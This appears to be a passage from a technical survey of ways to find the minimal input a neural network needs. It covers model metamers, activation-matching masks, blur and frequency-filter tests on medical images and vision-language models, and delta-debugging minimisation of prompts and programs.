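where a is the first unit's activation and δ is the rate at which the divergence changes with the second unit's input. In the two-input example, the first entry was 2 × 1 × (−0.036). If δ is zero, the entry is zero however active the first unit is. Gradient matching thus ignores activity that has no effect on the prediction, while activation matching usually counts it. Activation matching, however, can keep track of where in the image a pattern appears, which a filter's gradient adds up and loses.

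In an early version, *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) reconstructed images from the activations of a convolutional network, with a penalty that favoured smooth results. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked like the original photograph but became fuzzier in deeper layers. They also made several reconstructions from the same deep layer to see which differences between images the network ignored. The strength of the penalty affected the reconstructions, and they chose it for each layer partly by judging the results.

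In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) deliberately dropped the penalty. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network. To make one, they started from random noise and changed it by gradient descent until the activations matched. If the match is close, all later stages match too, including the output, but earlier stages can differ.

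The network's activations for a metamer and its original had to be much more alike than those for randomly paired training examples, by three measures, and the network had to give both the same class. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For ten standard image networks, they recognised metamers from early stages fairly well, but their accuracy fell nearly to the level of guessing at the latest stages. Many late-stage metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, and so did two networks that recognise spoken words.

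These metamers contain a great deal of noisy detail, which the search doesn't penalise, so they are not simplified inputs. But they show that images with matching outputs can look very different. A network may respond in the same way to a photograph, a cartoon and a field of noise, and SimpleBits will select the cartoon because Glow gives it the shortest code. Comparing gradients in every layer may rule out many late-stage metamers, since their early activations can differ from those of the original image, but Schirrmeister and colleagues did not test this.

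In one metamer experiment, Feather and colleagues tested the effect of preferring smooth images. They made a second set of metamers for AlexNet, an older image classifier, with a smoothness penalty and a limit on the range of pixel values. People recognised these more often than the first set, but still much less often than natural images. The network was the same and the search still matched its activations to the original image's, so the improvement came from the preferences added to the search. Feather and colleagues warn that such preferences can hide how much networks and people differ in which images they treat as the same. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) similarly reports that changing the loss function used to generate the images can lead to very different conclusions about whether networks match human perception.

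So a recognisable simplified image from SimpleBits is poor evidence that the classifier processes the picture as we do, because the generative model may have made the image recognisable.

### When several networks have to agree

Changing the network can also make metamers more recognisable. In the same study, adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered to mislead it, had a larger effect than the smoothness penalty. Training with random alterations of the same size didn't have this effect. Even so, people did not fully recognise late-stage metamers from any network in the study.

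Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on other networks. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet50. Across many networks and stages, the metamers that people recognised were mostly those that other networks also recognised. The researchers conclude that each network is insensitive to differences that affect other networks as well as people. Other networks were better at recognising metamers from adversarially trained networks, so this training seems to remove some of the insensitivity peculiar to each network.

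Searching for an image that works for several networks should exclude noise patterns that work for only one. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) tried this by switching between networks every few steps of the search. Metamers from the late layers of single networks were still unrecognisable, but some made for groups of convolutional networks looked natural. However, these images reveal less about any one network, because the search has to keep what every network in the group needs.

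Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026), in *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, measured transfer more systematically. They used the internal features of 80 image classifiers to predict brain activity in people viewing photographs. They grouped the classifiers into 15 families with similar designs, then made 9,000 images that each preserved the predicted brain responses for every member of one family. They tested each image on all the families, using a scale where 0 means no change in the predicted responses and 1 means a change as large as the average difference between two unrelated photographs.

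The average error was 0.087 within the family an image was made for and 0.413 in other families. The images therefore kept a fair amount of the information other families needed, but much less than they kept for their own family. This pattern was very stable, with a reliability of 0.977 out of 1 when Ono and colleagues compared results from two halves of the photographs.

Transfer also depended on direction, so images made for family A could work better for B than images made for B worked for A. This could happen if A's predictions depended on colour and shape while B's depended only on shape. An image made for A would then keep the shape that B uses, but an image made for B could have the wrong colours for A. Most of this difference came from general tendencies of each family rather than from particular pairs. The study concerns predicted brain responses, so it doesn't show how often class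 labels transfer, but it gives a reason to test simplified images on other networks in both directions.

### Masks that preserve activations

Activations can also serve as the preservation criterion in a search for a mask. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train a small network on one photograph at a time to produce a mask of zeros and ones. Their loss compares the classifier's activations on the original and masked images at several layers, and adds terms for:

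- the KL divergence between the two outputs;
- the probability of the original label on the masked image;
- the probability of that label when random values replace the black background;
- the area and roughness of the mask.

In their examples, the masks also suggested why ResNet-18 made mistakes. It labelled a wooden toilet seat "paint brush", and the mask kept the decorative print on the seat. It labelled a stinkhorn mushroom "goldfish", and the mask kept background regions along with the mushroom. These explanations resemble those from SimpleBits, but Suhail and colleagues did not check them by editing the photographs.

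*EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) tests how the parts of the loss affect the mask. With only the activation-matching terms and no penalty on size, the mask kept nearly the whole image. With large penalties on area and roughness, it shrank to a small part of the object, and without the area penalty it covered the whole object. The size of a mask therefore depends heavily on the weights of the loss terms, which the researchers adjusted for each photograph. The weight on area was 5.3 for a picture of a jackfruit and 80 for a picture of a window shade, so the sizes of those two masks can't be compared.

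The masks also do not preserve the output very closely. In one example, a mask that kept about 5% of the pixels raised the classifier's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53. For a photograph of green apples, confidence rose from 0.10 to 0.62. The KL divergence for the apple photograph is therefore at least 0.59 nats, regardless of how the probabilities of the other classes changed. This is more than twenty times the divergence for reduced input A in the dog example from the first section.

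The weights explain why. For the apples, Suhail and colleagues gave the label term a weight of 10 and the KL term a weight of 0.64. The KL term is lowest when confidence stays at 0.10, while the label term keeps falling as confidence approaches 1. If a is the weight on the label term, b the weight on the KL term and p the original confidence, the two terms together are lowest at a confidence of

(a + b · p) / (a + b) = (10 + 0.64 × 0.10) / 10.64 ≈ 0.95

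So the search could lower the loss by making the classifier far more confident than it had been. SimpleBits avoids this problem in principle, because both parts of its prediction-difference loss grow when the simplified image makes the classifier too confident.

Average confidence also rose when the researchers applied the method to medical images in *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026), from 85% to 96% on slides of breast tissue and from 75% to 93% on photographs of skin lesions. They present the rise as an improvement, but the masks probably hid evidence against the diagnosis, as blurring the bumper did in the truck photograph.

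### Choosing which output to preserve

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, ran the same mask search three times and changed only what it had to preserve. Their method, SEAMS, minimises

‖g(x′) − g(x)‖² + λ · α

where g is the chosen output of the network, x′ is the masked image and α is a limit on the mask's size that the search adjusts as it goes. The options for g were the probability of the predicted class, a list of numbers that summarises the whole image, and a separate list for each patch of the image.

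Preserving the summary gave compact masks over the main object, while preserving the class probability gave masks over the parts that distinguish the class. Preserving the lists for separate patches spread the mask across the object. A small mask may therefore be enough to preserve the label but not the network's internal description of the picture, so what the network needs depends on which layer is chosen.

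Trędowicz and colleagues also ran two kinds of test that the post-training SimpleBits study did not include. The first measured how well the masks preserved the prediction with a different fill-in from the one used in the search. They kept the top 10% of pixels and filled the rest by interpolating from neighbouring pixels, as Rong and colleagues had suggested. With the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the average probability of the class was 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the best competing method and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. The masks therefore did not depend entirely on the fill-in used to find them.

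The second test repeated the search from different random starting points. Masks for the same network had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, while the correlation between masks for a small vision transformer and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network, was only 0.27 to 0.33. Masks therefore differed much more between networks than between runs, which is good evidence that the two networks need different pixels, at least with this search. The same test would be useful for SimpleBits, because a simplified image that changed a lot between runs would not reliably show what caused a mistake.

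Trędowicz and colleagues caution that their masks are sufficient only together with the fill-in used in the search. They fill the hidden pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. As with extremal perturbations, the blurred copy can still supply colours that the mask leaves out.

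## Blurring and filtering images to see when the answer changes

In controlled degradation, researchers choose in advance one kind of information to remove, such as fine detail. The searches described so far instead choose what to remove by repeatedly testing the network. Researchers remove more of the chosen information at each step and record the step at which the network's answer changes. If a network still classifies a photograph as "dog" when the image is too blurred to show any fur, the network did not need the fur's texture.

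Filtering an image doesn't identify the smallest input the network needs. A heavily blurred picture still contains the colours and layout of the whole scene, and the network may not need most of those either. But applying the same filter to every image avoids two problems with searching. The result can't be an odd pattern that a search found because it suited one network, and the choice of what to remove can't reveal the answer. Researchers can also show the filtered images to people and compare their answers with the network's. Like searching, however, filtering gives the network unfamiliar inputs.

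### Mammograms without fine detail

An image is a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves make up broad areas of light and dark, and fast waves make up edges and texture. A low-pass filter weakens the fast waves, which blurs the image, while a high-pass filter removes the slow ones.

Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, used a low-pass filter to compare radiologists with neural networks. (They released a first version in 2020.) They argue that for this purpose it matters more to know exactly what a test removes than for the test to be realistic. Moving a network to another hospital is realistic, for example, but nobody knows which information changes. Their filter multiplies the strength of each wave by

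exp(−D² / 2D₀²)

where D is the frequency of the wave and D₀ is the cutoff. A wave at the cutoff keeps 61% of its strength, and a wave at twice the cutoff keeps 14%.

Ten radiologists each read the same 720 breast-screening exams. They saw each exam only once, at one of nine randomly chosen levels, from unfiltered to a cutoff wavelength of 4 millimetres on the breast. Five networks read every exam at every level. Because each radiologist had read only a ninth of the combinations, the researchers fitted a statistical model to fill in the rest:

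P(reader calls the case malignant) = σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

Here σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. The four terms stand for the type of lesion, the individual case, the effect of the filter on that type of lesion, and the habits of the individual reader. The researchers compared γ across filter levels, which separates the effect of the filter from the other three.

The results depended on the type of lesion. Filtering made both radiologists and networks worse at detecting microcalcifications, which are tiny specks of calcium. With soft tissue lesions, such as masses, filtering had almost no effect on the radiologists but made the networks less confident and less able to separate malignant cases from the others. When Makino and colleagues pooled the two types, radiologists and networks seemed to respond similarly.

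The researchers then trained new networks on filtered mammograms. For microcalcifications, most of the drop in performance remained, so the filter had removed information that the task requires. For soft tissue lesions, the new networks separated the cases about as well as networks trained and tested on clear images. Fine detail was therefore unnecessary for that task, even though the original networks performed worse without it. Those networks may have relied on fine detail, or they may have handled unfamiliar, smooth images badly.

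To find where in the image the filtering had its effect, the researchers had seven radiologists mark up to three suspicious regions per image in 120 of the exams. For soft tissue lesions, filtering only the area outside these regions harmed the original networks' performance about as much as filtering the whole image.

The finding that radiologists were unaffected is less certain than the findings about the networks. The exams included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions, which gives about 33 readings by radiologists at each filter level.

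### Predicting race from filtered X-rays

*Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021) found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally can't do. The researchers filtered the images to look for the information that made this possible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network scores a random patient from the group in question higher than a random patient from outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and networks trained on unfiltered X-rays reached 0.93 or more.

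In this experiment, the researchers trained a new network for each filter setting, unlike in the main mammogram experiment. With a low-pass filter, performance stayed high until the images were obviously blurred. With a high-pass filter, it stayed high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the image was an X-ray.

A band-pass filter works like a test of sufficiency because it keeps only one range of frequencies, and a notch filter works like a test of necessity because it removes only that range. For one fairly low range, networks scored 0.86 for white patients when given only that range and 0.90 when given everything else. The range was nearly sufficient but far from necessary, like "superb" in the film review. Results were similar when the images were shrunk. The AUC was 0.95 to 0.96 at 160 × 160 pixels, 0.78 to 0.79 at 32 × 32, and 0.63 to 0.66 at 4 × 4.

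As in other retraining tests, these scores apply to the new networks, not to one trained on ordinary X-rays. The researchers also tested blurred images on a network trained on clear ones. In the final version of the study, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022), the AUC fell to 0.64 to 0.72. Some of that drop may have occurred because the network hadn't been trained on blurred images.

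### Blurring until a vision-language model changes its answer

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred the images in twelve question-answering benchmarks and left the questions unchanged. They tested three small open models from 2024 and 2025: Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and LLaVA-v1.6 with 7 billion.

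Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels in a square around it, called the kernel. The kernels measured 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, 7×7, 11×11, 15×15, 31×31 and 61×61 pixels. The 1×1 kernel leaves the image unchanged, so only the other seven degraded it. At 61×61, object outlines were impossible to make out. The models always gave their most probable answer, so an answer could change only because the image had changed.

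Zhou and colleagues count an answer as unchanged at a given level only if it matched the original at that level and at every weaker one. In one of their examples, the answers to a multiple-choice question were A, A, A, C, C, A, C, A. Comparing only the first and last answers would count this as unchanged. Under the stricter rule, the answer counts as changed from 7×7 onward, even where it returns to A.

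The rule is meant to exclude lucky matches. If a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, its answer for one degraded image matches the original answer with probability 1/2. Seven independent guesses all match with probability (1/2)⁷ = 1/128, or about 0.8%. Zhou and colleagues offer this calculation as an illustration. Real answers aren't independent, because neighbouring blur levels produce similar images. The rule also can't exclude a model that answers "no" to every question, since its answer stays the same at all seven levels.

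Averaged over the benchmarks, the results at the strongest blur were:

| | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | LLaVA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as on the clear image | 49.2% | 45.2% | 57.6% |
| Same answer at every level | 32.2% | 28.7% | 48.1% |
| Change in accuracy, all questions (points) | −22.8 | −28.4 | −12.4 |
| Change in accuracy, unchanged answers only (points) | +0.3 | +3.1 | +0.9 |

Answers stayed the same especially often on RePOPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture. About half of them didn't change at any level, and 93.3% of those were correct, while accuracy on all questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. Many answers also stayed the same on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions from many disciplines. HallusionBench separates questions that depend on the image from questions where the image only supplements information a model may already have. For both Qwen models, the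 accuracy of unchanged answers fell faster on the questions that depend on the image. The larger Qwen model had fewer unchanged answers than the smaller one on some benchmarks and more on others.

The 93.3% on RePOPE measures how accurate the model was, before any blurring, on the questions whose answers didn't change. An unchanged answer is correct only if the original answer was, so the figure doesn't show that the model could still find the objects after blurring.

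A default answer could explain all of the RePOPE figures. Suppose that half the named objects are present and that a model answers "no" to everything once the blur is strong. Every original "no", about half of the answers, stays the same, and most of these are correct because the model was accurate on clear images. Every original "yes" changes, usually from right to wrong, so overall accuracy falls to about 50%. The reported figures also imply that the answers that had changed during blurring were only about 20% correct at the end. A default would explain this low accuracy, since random guessing would get about 50% right. Counting the "yes" and "no" answers separately would test this explanation.

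Zhou and colleagues caution that an unchanged answer can be justified when the blurred image still contains enough evidence. For example, a model can identify the colour of the sky without sharp edges. The answer may also stay the same because the question reveals it, or because the model encodes the decisive detail internally but makes little use of it. Blurring alone can't distinguish between these explanations, but other experiments can.

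### When coarse cues are enough

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on images from which they had removed information in several ways. On POPE, the benchmark RePOPE is based on, the models were still 76% to 81% accurate with three quarters of the image blacked out, compared with 50% to 57% with no image. The remaining quarter therefore supplied much of the evidence they needed, similar to how background pixels could be enough for ImageNet classifiers.

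Deleting a random 75% of the pieces into which a model divides an image had even less effect, lowering the scores of two of the models by only about three points. Lan and colleagues point out that this test is weaker than it looks. They deleted the pieces after the model's image encoder had mixed information between them, so the remaining pieces could still contain information about parts of the deleted ones.

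They then took images that contained the object in the question and removed only that object. They blacked out its exact shape, blacked out a box around it, or used an image generator to replace it with something else. The table gives the share of "yes" answers to the question of whether the object was there.

| | Original | Shape blacked out | Box blacked out | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
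| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

"Yes" is still a reasonable answer after the first two edits. A black patch in the shape of a baseball glove still shows the glove's outline, and a black box on a player's hand may well hide a glove. Replacing the object is a stricter test, because the model can see what is there instead and should answer "no". The share of "yes" answers fell much further, but was still between 27% and 63%. In those cases, the rest of the scene or a tendency to say "yes" affected the answer more than the visible replacement did.

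Lan and colleagues also recorded the margin between the two answers, log p(yes) − log p(no). Removing the object lowered this margin even when the answer stayed "yes". For example, if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the margin falls from 4.6 to 0.4, but the answer is still "yes".

### When the question gives the answer away

The direct test is to remove the image and keep the question. (The earlier word-deletion experiments on questions about images did the reverse, shortening the question and keeping the image.) Zhou and colleagues ran this test on 42,078 questions from the same twelve benchmarks:

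| | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | LLaVA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, clear image | 65.0% | 68.1% | 54.7% |
| Accuracy, strongest blur | 37.2% | 34.1% | 34.8% |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.8% | 37.8% | 34.2% |
| Same answer as on clear image, strongest blur | 46.9% | 42.6% | 53.5% |
| Same answer as on clear image, no image | 43.8% | 45.1% | 46.9% |

(These figures pool all the questions, so they differ slightly from the averages over benchmarks.)

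At the strongest blur, the models were about as accurate as with no image, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was slightly less accurate. Coarse cues in the most blurred images therefore added little overall, although they may have helped on some questions and misled on others. Much of the agreement with the original answers probably comes from the wording of the question, guesses among a few options and default answers. Coarse cues better explain answers that stay the same under weaker blur or partial masking.

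When asked what some cows were eating, the larger Qwen model answered "hay" at every blur level, although the correct answer was "grains". As the blur increased, its explanation stopped describing the picture and relied instead on the usual association between cows and hay. In another example, the numbers the model reported reading from the image changed with the blur, but it still gave the same correct difference between them. Explanations like these can be poor evidence of how a model reached its answer.

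*Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (Pitta, Kouwenhoven and Verhoef, 2025) found that Llama 3.2 Vision also often described made-up content when it had little or no visual information. The model had to decide whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Random cropping lowered its accuracy from 44.5% to 34.4%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. But the model was not much better than guessing even with full images, so this task can't show much about what information it needed.

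Models also seldom answer that they can't tell. When Lan and colleagues allowed "unknown" as an answer and removed the image, six of the seven models never chose "unknown", and the seventh chose it 11% of the time. Two of those six were able to give that answer, since they chose it about 80% of the time when the image was three quarters noise.

### When a model encodes a detail but does not use it

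Zhou and colleagues studied unused information with 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes a familiar number, such as the number of legs on an ostrich from two to three. The smaller Qwen model counted correctly in 138 of the original images but in only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 originals, it gave the same answer for the edited version.

They then trained a small network, called a probe, at each layer to read the count from the model's activations. In 49.8% of the cases where the smaller Qwen model gave the familiar number for an edited image, a reliable probe at one or more intermediate layers gave the true count a probability above 50%. For the larger model, the figure was 62.5%. In these cases, the information had apparently passed through the image encoder but did not determine the answer. The percentages may be somewhat high, because a case counts if a probe succeeds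 at any of several layers. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model could have used the information in that form.

To test cause and effect, the researchers also ran the smaller model on the original image but replaced its activations at the last position of the prompt with those from the edited image. Replacing them in early layers barely affected the answer. In the final layer, it raised the score of the true count relative to the familiar one by 0.301 on average. A replacement in that layer carries over the edit's whole effect on the answer, so a third leg multiplied the odds of "three" over "two" by only about e^0.301 ≈ 1.35, which is seldom enough to change the answer if the model initially gives "two" a much higher score.

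Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, measured when models follow the image rather than the expected answer. In one of their pictures, a pirate has an eagle on his shoulder instead of the expected parrot. The image and the expectation lead to different answers, so the answer shows which one the model followed. For each of eleven open models, they kept only the pictures, about 400, for which the model gave the expected answer when it had no image. With clear images, the models followed the image in 64% to 82% of cases.

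The researchers then blurred the images or added noise, and fitted the formula

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a · ln τ − b · π + c

P is the probability that the answer follows the image. The clarity τ equals 1/(1 + σ²) for a blur of radius σ, and π measures how strongly the model favors the expected answer without an image. For LLaVA-1.5, the coefficient a on ln τ was 0.31. A blur radius of 3 gives τ = 0.1, which roughly halves the odds of following the image (e^(0.31 × ln 0.1) ≈ 0.49). The formula applies the same factor whether the expectation is weak or strong, and the researchers found little sign that the effects of blur and expectation interact.

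Ten of the eleven models clearly showed both effects. Clarity also mattered for three recent commercial models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. But together the two effects explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in new cases, so the formula can't reliably predict when a particular answer will change.

Most of the image's influence came from the unexpected object. For LLaVA-1.5, the strongest blur lowered the share of answers that followed the image from 78% to 38%. Making only the object sharp again, typically about a tenth of the pixels, raised the share by 35 points. Sharpening an equal area elsewhere added 5.5 points, and sharpening everything except the object added 24. On clear images, increasing the object's sharpness or contrast did not help any of the nine models tested, so image quality is probably not the reason a model ignores an object in a clear image. Amplifying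 20 of the model's internal components that carry the image's answer corrected 12% to 33% of these cases in nine models, which supports the idea that the information was present but had too little influence.

Vankadaru and DuTell also found that shrinking an image after blurring it can remove most of the blur's effect, which is a problem for any blur test. Many models shrink images before processing them, and shrinking itself averages neighbouring pixels. If a photograph 3,360 pixels wide is reduced to 336, a blur a few pixels across almost disappears. For three models with small fixed input sizes, blurring the full-size image gave values of a between −0.01 and 0.07, which would suggest that clarity hardly matters, while blurring after resizing gave 0.31 to 0.33. Zhou and colleagues specify their kernels in pixels. If they blurred the images before resizing, a 61×61 kernel removed much less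 from the large photographs in HR-Bench, a high-resolution benchmark, than from small pictures, so survival rates on the two can't be compared directly.

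## Cutting prompts to the smallest version that works

Researchers who want to shorten a language model's prompt first have to decide which changes to the reply are acceptable. With a classifier, they can check whether the label stays the same, but two long replies with the same meaning rarely match word for word. Even the same prompt can lead to different replies, because a language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

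### When two replies count as the same

The loosest common criterion for a shortened prompt is the task score, which measures only whether the final answer is still correct. A stricter one requires the logical content extracted from the reply, such as a formula, to stay the same. Researchers can also use a second network to score how similar in meaning the replies to the original and shortened prompts are.

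Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, compare all the replies a model might give. They sample n replies d₁, …, dₙ using the original prompt x, then calculate how much less likely each one is with the new prompt x′:

KL(x ‖ x′) ≈ (1/n) Σ [ln P(dᵢ | x) − ln P(dᵢ | x′)]

Suppose two sampled replies have log-probabilities of −40 and −55 with the original prompt, and −44 and −57 with the new one. The differences are 4 and 2, so the estimate is their average, 3 nats. A typical reply is about 20 times less likely with the new prompt (e³ ≈ 20). This criterion requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

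The criteria often give different results. In *CAVEWOMAN*, Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026) removed words such as "the", "of" and "and" from yes-or-no questions about short passages. GPT-4o still answered 74.1% correctly, but only 35.6% of its replies implied, and were implied by, its reply to the full question. At least 38.5% of the replies were therefore correct but failed the stricter test. In *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, similarity scores stayed fairly high on maths problems, but the model's answers to reconstructed versions of the shortened prompts matched its answers to the original prompts only 35.2% of the time.

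### Delta debugging

Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt published delta debugging in 2002 to help programmers find the part of an input that makes a program crash. For prompts, researchers replace "the program still crashes" with "the output is still the same". The search works as follows:

1. Split the prompt into two parts.
2. Test each part alone. If one preserves the output, discard everything else and return to step 1.
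3. Otherwise, remove each part in turn and test what remains. If a remainder preserves the output, keep it and repeat from step 2 with one part fewer, but never fewer than two.
4. If no test succeeds, split the text into twice as many parts and repeat from step 2. Stop when every part is a single piece and no piece can go.

Suppose a prompt has eight lines, and the model needs only lines 3 and 6, but needs both.

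| Lines left | Parts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 1–4, 5–8 | No test succeeds, so split further |
| 1–8 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | Remove 1–2 |
| 3–8 | 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | Remove 7–8 |
| 3–6 | 3–4, 5–6 | No test succeeds, so split further |
| 3–6 | 3, 4, 5, 6 | Remove 4 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 3, 5, 6 | Remove 5 |
| 3, 6 | 3, 6 | No test succeeds, so stop |

The search can discard large blocks early, which saves many tests when most of a prompt is unnecessary. In the worst case, the number of tests still grows with the square of the prompt's length.

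The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining piece changes the output. As with the greedy searches described earlier, it may not be subset-minimal. For instance, the search could keep the lines that open and close an example because deleting either one alone would change the output, even if deleting both would not.

### One prompt, six models

*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* applies delta debugging to a 1,749-character prompt that shows a model how to turn descriptions of Python functions into logic. The prompt's worked example breaks each description into numbered constraints, such as "C4: returns a new list", and joins them in a formula, P1 → (C1 ∧ C2 ∧ …). The model must then do the same for two new pairs of descriptions.

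The search accepted a shortened prompt only if the model produced the same formulas for both pairs as it had with the full prompt, and did so again when the researchers repeated the test.

| Model | Characters removed, temperature 0 | Characters removed, temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 48.3% | 55.1% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 63.5% | 72.8% |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 38.4% | 49.7% |
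| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 70.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 87.3% | 84.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 79.8% | 78.4% |

Temperature controls how random the model's choices are, and at 0 the model always takes the most probable token. Raising the temperature had no consistent effect. The average cut was 65.3%.

The two largest models needed the least text. The researchers fitted a line that predicts a further cut of 4.3 percentage points for every additional 10 billion parameters. But the twelve runs come from only six models, and the line explains only about half the variation. Gemma needed much less text than a Llama model of almost the same size, while Mistral needed the most despite being three times larger than Llama 3.1. The researchers also report that "architecture family" explains 91% of the variation, but they treat each of the six models as its own family, so this mostly shows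 that two runs of the same model gave similar results.

The search removed 72.6% of the notes explaining how one description relates to the next, but only 42.6% of the labels P1 and P2 and 45.5% of the constraints. The researchers conclude that models rely on the structure of an example more than on its prose. These shares varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 26 percentage points, and their ranking could differ for another prompt.

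Some minimised prompts were unreliable. When the researchers ran each one ten more times at temperature 0, four of the six models always reproduced the original constraints, but Mistral wrote one of the required formulas in only one run out of ten. A prompt that works a tenth of the time has only a 1% chance of passing two tests in a row, but a long search gives unstable prompts many chances to pass.

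The researchers then gave each minimised prompt to the other five models. At temperature 0, 22 of the 30 combinations produced usable output, with an average accuracy of 78.1%. Counting the other eight as zero lowers the average to about 57%. Longer prompts generally transferred better. Gemma's prompt of about 90 tokens worked for every other model, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. Llama 3.3's prompt of about 29 tokens averaged less than 50%. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's prompt had about 63 tokens and worked for none of the others. At temperature 0.5, the search left that Qwen model with a prompt of about 97 tokens, which worked for all five other models.

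A model sometimes did better with another model's minimised prompt than with its own. The largest Qwen model was 90.8% accurate with its own but 100% accurate with three of the others. The shortest prompt that passes the search is therefore not necessarily the most useful one, even for the model that produced it.

All of these results come from one example prompt and two test cases, on models far smaller than today's leading ones. The search checked every cut on the same two test cases that the researchers later used to measure accuracy, so some of the deleted text might have mattered for a third test case.

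### Programs and internal units

Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour (2021), in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification*, used delta debugging on four networks that processed computer programs. Two predicted the name of a Java method from its body, and two searched for places where a Python program used the wrong variable. The test for whether a prediction had been preserved was simple because each network gave a short, definite answer.

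The search removed an average of 61% to 62% of the tokens for the naming networks and 89% to 94% of the removable tokens for the bug finders. It could not remove variable names from the Python programs because they were the possible answers. The naming networks required valid Java, which probably explains some of the difference. The search removed only slightly more when the prediction was wrong (64.8%) than when it was correct (62.9%), so a small reduced program is not a sign of a mistake.

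One Java method from an Android app was called onCreate. A programmer could guess the name from a call that sets up the screen, or from the line "super.onCreate", which suggests the method replaces an older one with the same name. The search removed the Android call and shortened "super" to "s" with almost no loss of confidence. The final code contained little more than a call to something named onCreate. Confidence fell from 1.0 to 0.46 during the search and finished at 0.79. Rabin and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a shortcut, though they accept that it may also have detected the other clues without needing them.

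*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies the algorithm inside image classifiers. It divides the network's activations near the output into units, which are feature maps in convolutional networks and image patches in transformers. The search zeroes groups of units and keeps the smallest set it can find that preserves the label. A heatmap shows where the remaining units are active. On 1,000 chest X-rays, the heatmaps scored 0.263 out of 1 for overlap with radiologists' markings, while the best of seven other methods scored 0.181.

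When a network's final layer adds up the units' contributions, Khadka and colleagues use a shortcut that tests each unit only once. They state that the result is still 1-minimal, but this can fail when some units count against the predicted class. Suppose three units contribute +1, +1.5 and −2 to the gap between the predicted class and its closest rival, for a total of 0.5. Removing either of the first two makes the gap negative, so the search keeps both, then removes the third. The gap is now 2.5, and the search could remove either of the two units it kept. Repeating the pass until it removes no more units would fix this.

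A small set of units also doesn't mean that the network needed only a small part of the image, because by this stage the network has mixed information from different areas, as in the deletion test by Lan and colleagues. In transformers, the search always keeps a summary token, which has already collected information from every patch. A few patches may be enough because this token contains most of the answer.

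### Which tasks survive shorter prompts

Delta debugging needs many runs of the model for each prompt. Scoring all the tokens once and deleting those with the lowest scores takes less compute. *FRUGALPROMPT* (Raiyan, Ishmam and colleagues, 2025) gets the scores from BERT, a much smaller network than the models that answer the prompts. The table shows accuracy for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, using one of the paper's two scoring methods.

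| Tokens kept | Sentiment of reviews | Commonsense questions | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.3% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| 80% | 94.8% | 86.2% | 66.9% |
| 60% | 94.3% | 83.8% | 36.2% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 81.6% | 23.1% |

Across all five models and both scoring methods, halving the prompt lowered maths accuracy by 43 to 69 points. A maths problem may mention each number only once, so if the 12 is cut from "12 pens at $3 each", the model can't recover it from the rest of the problem. A review usually repeats its opinion, so the model can still recognise that opinion with half the words removed.

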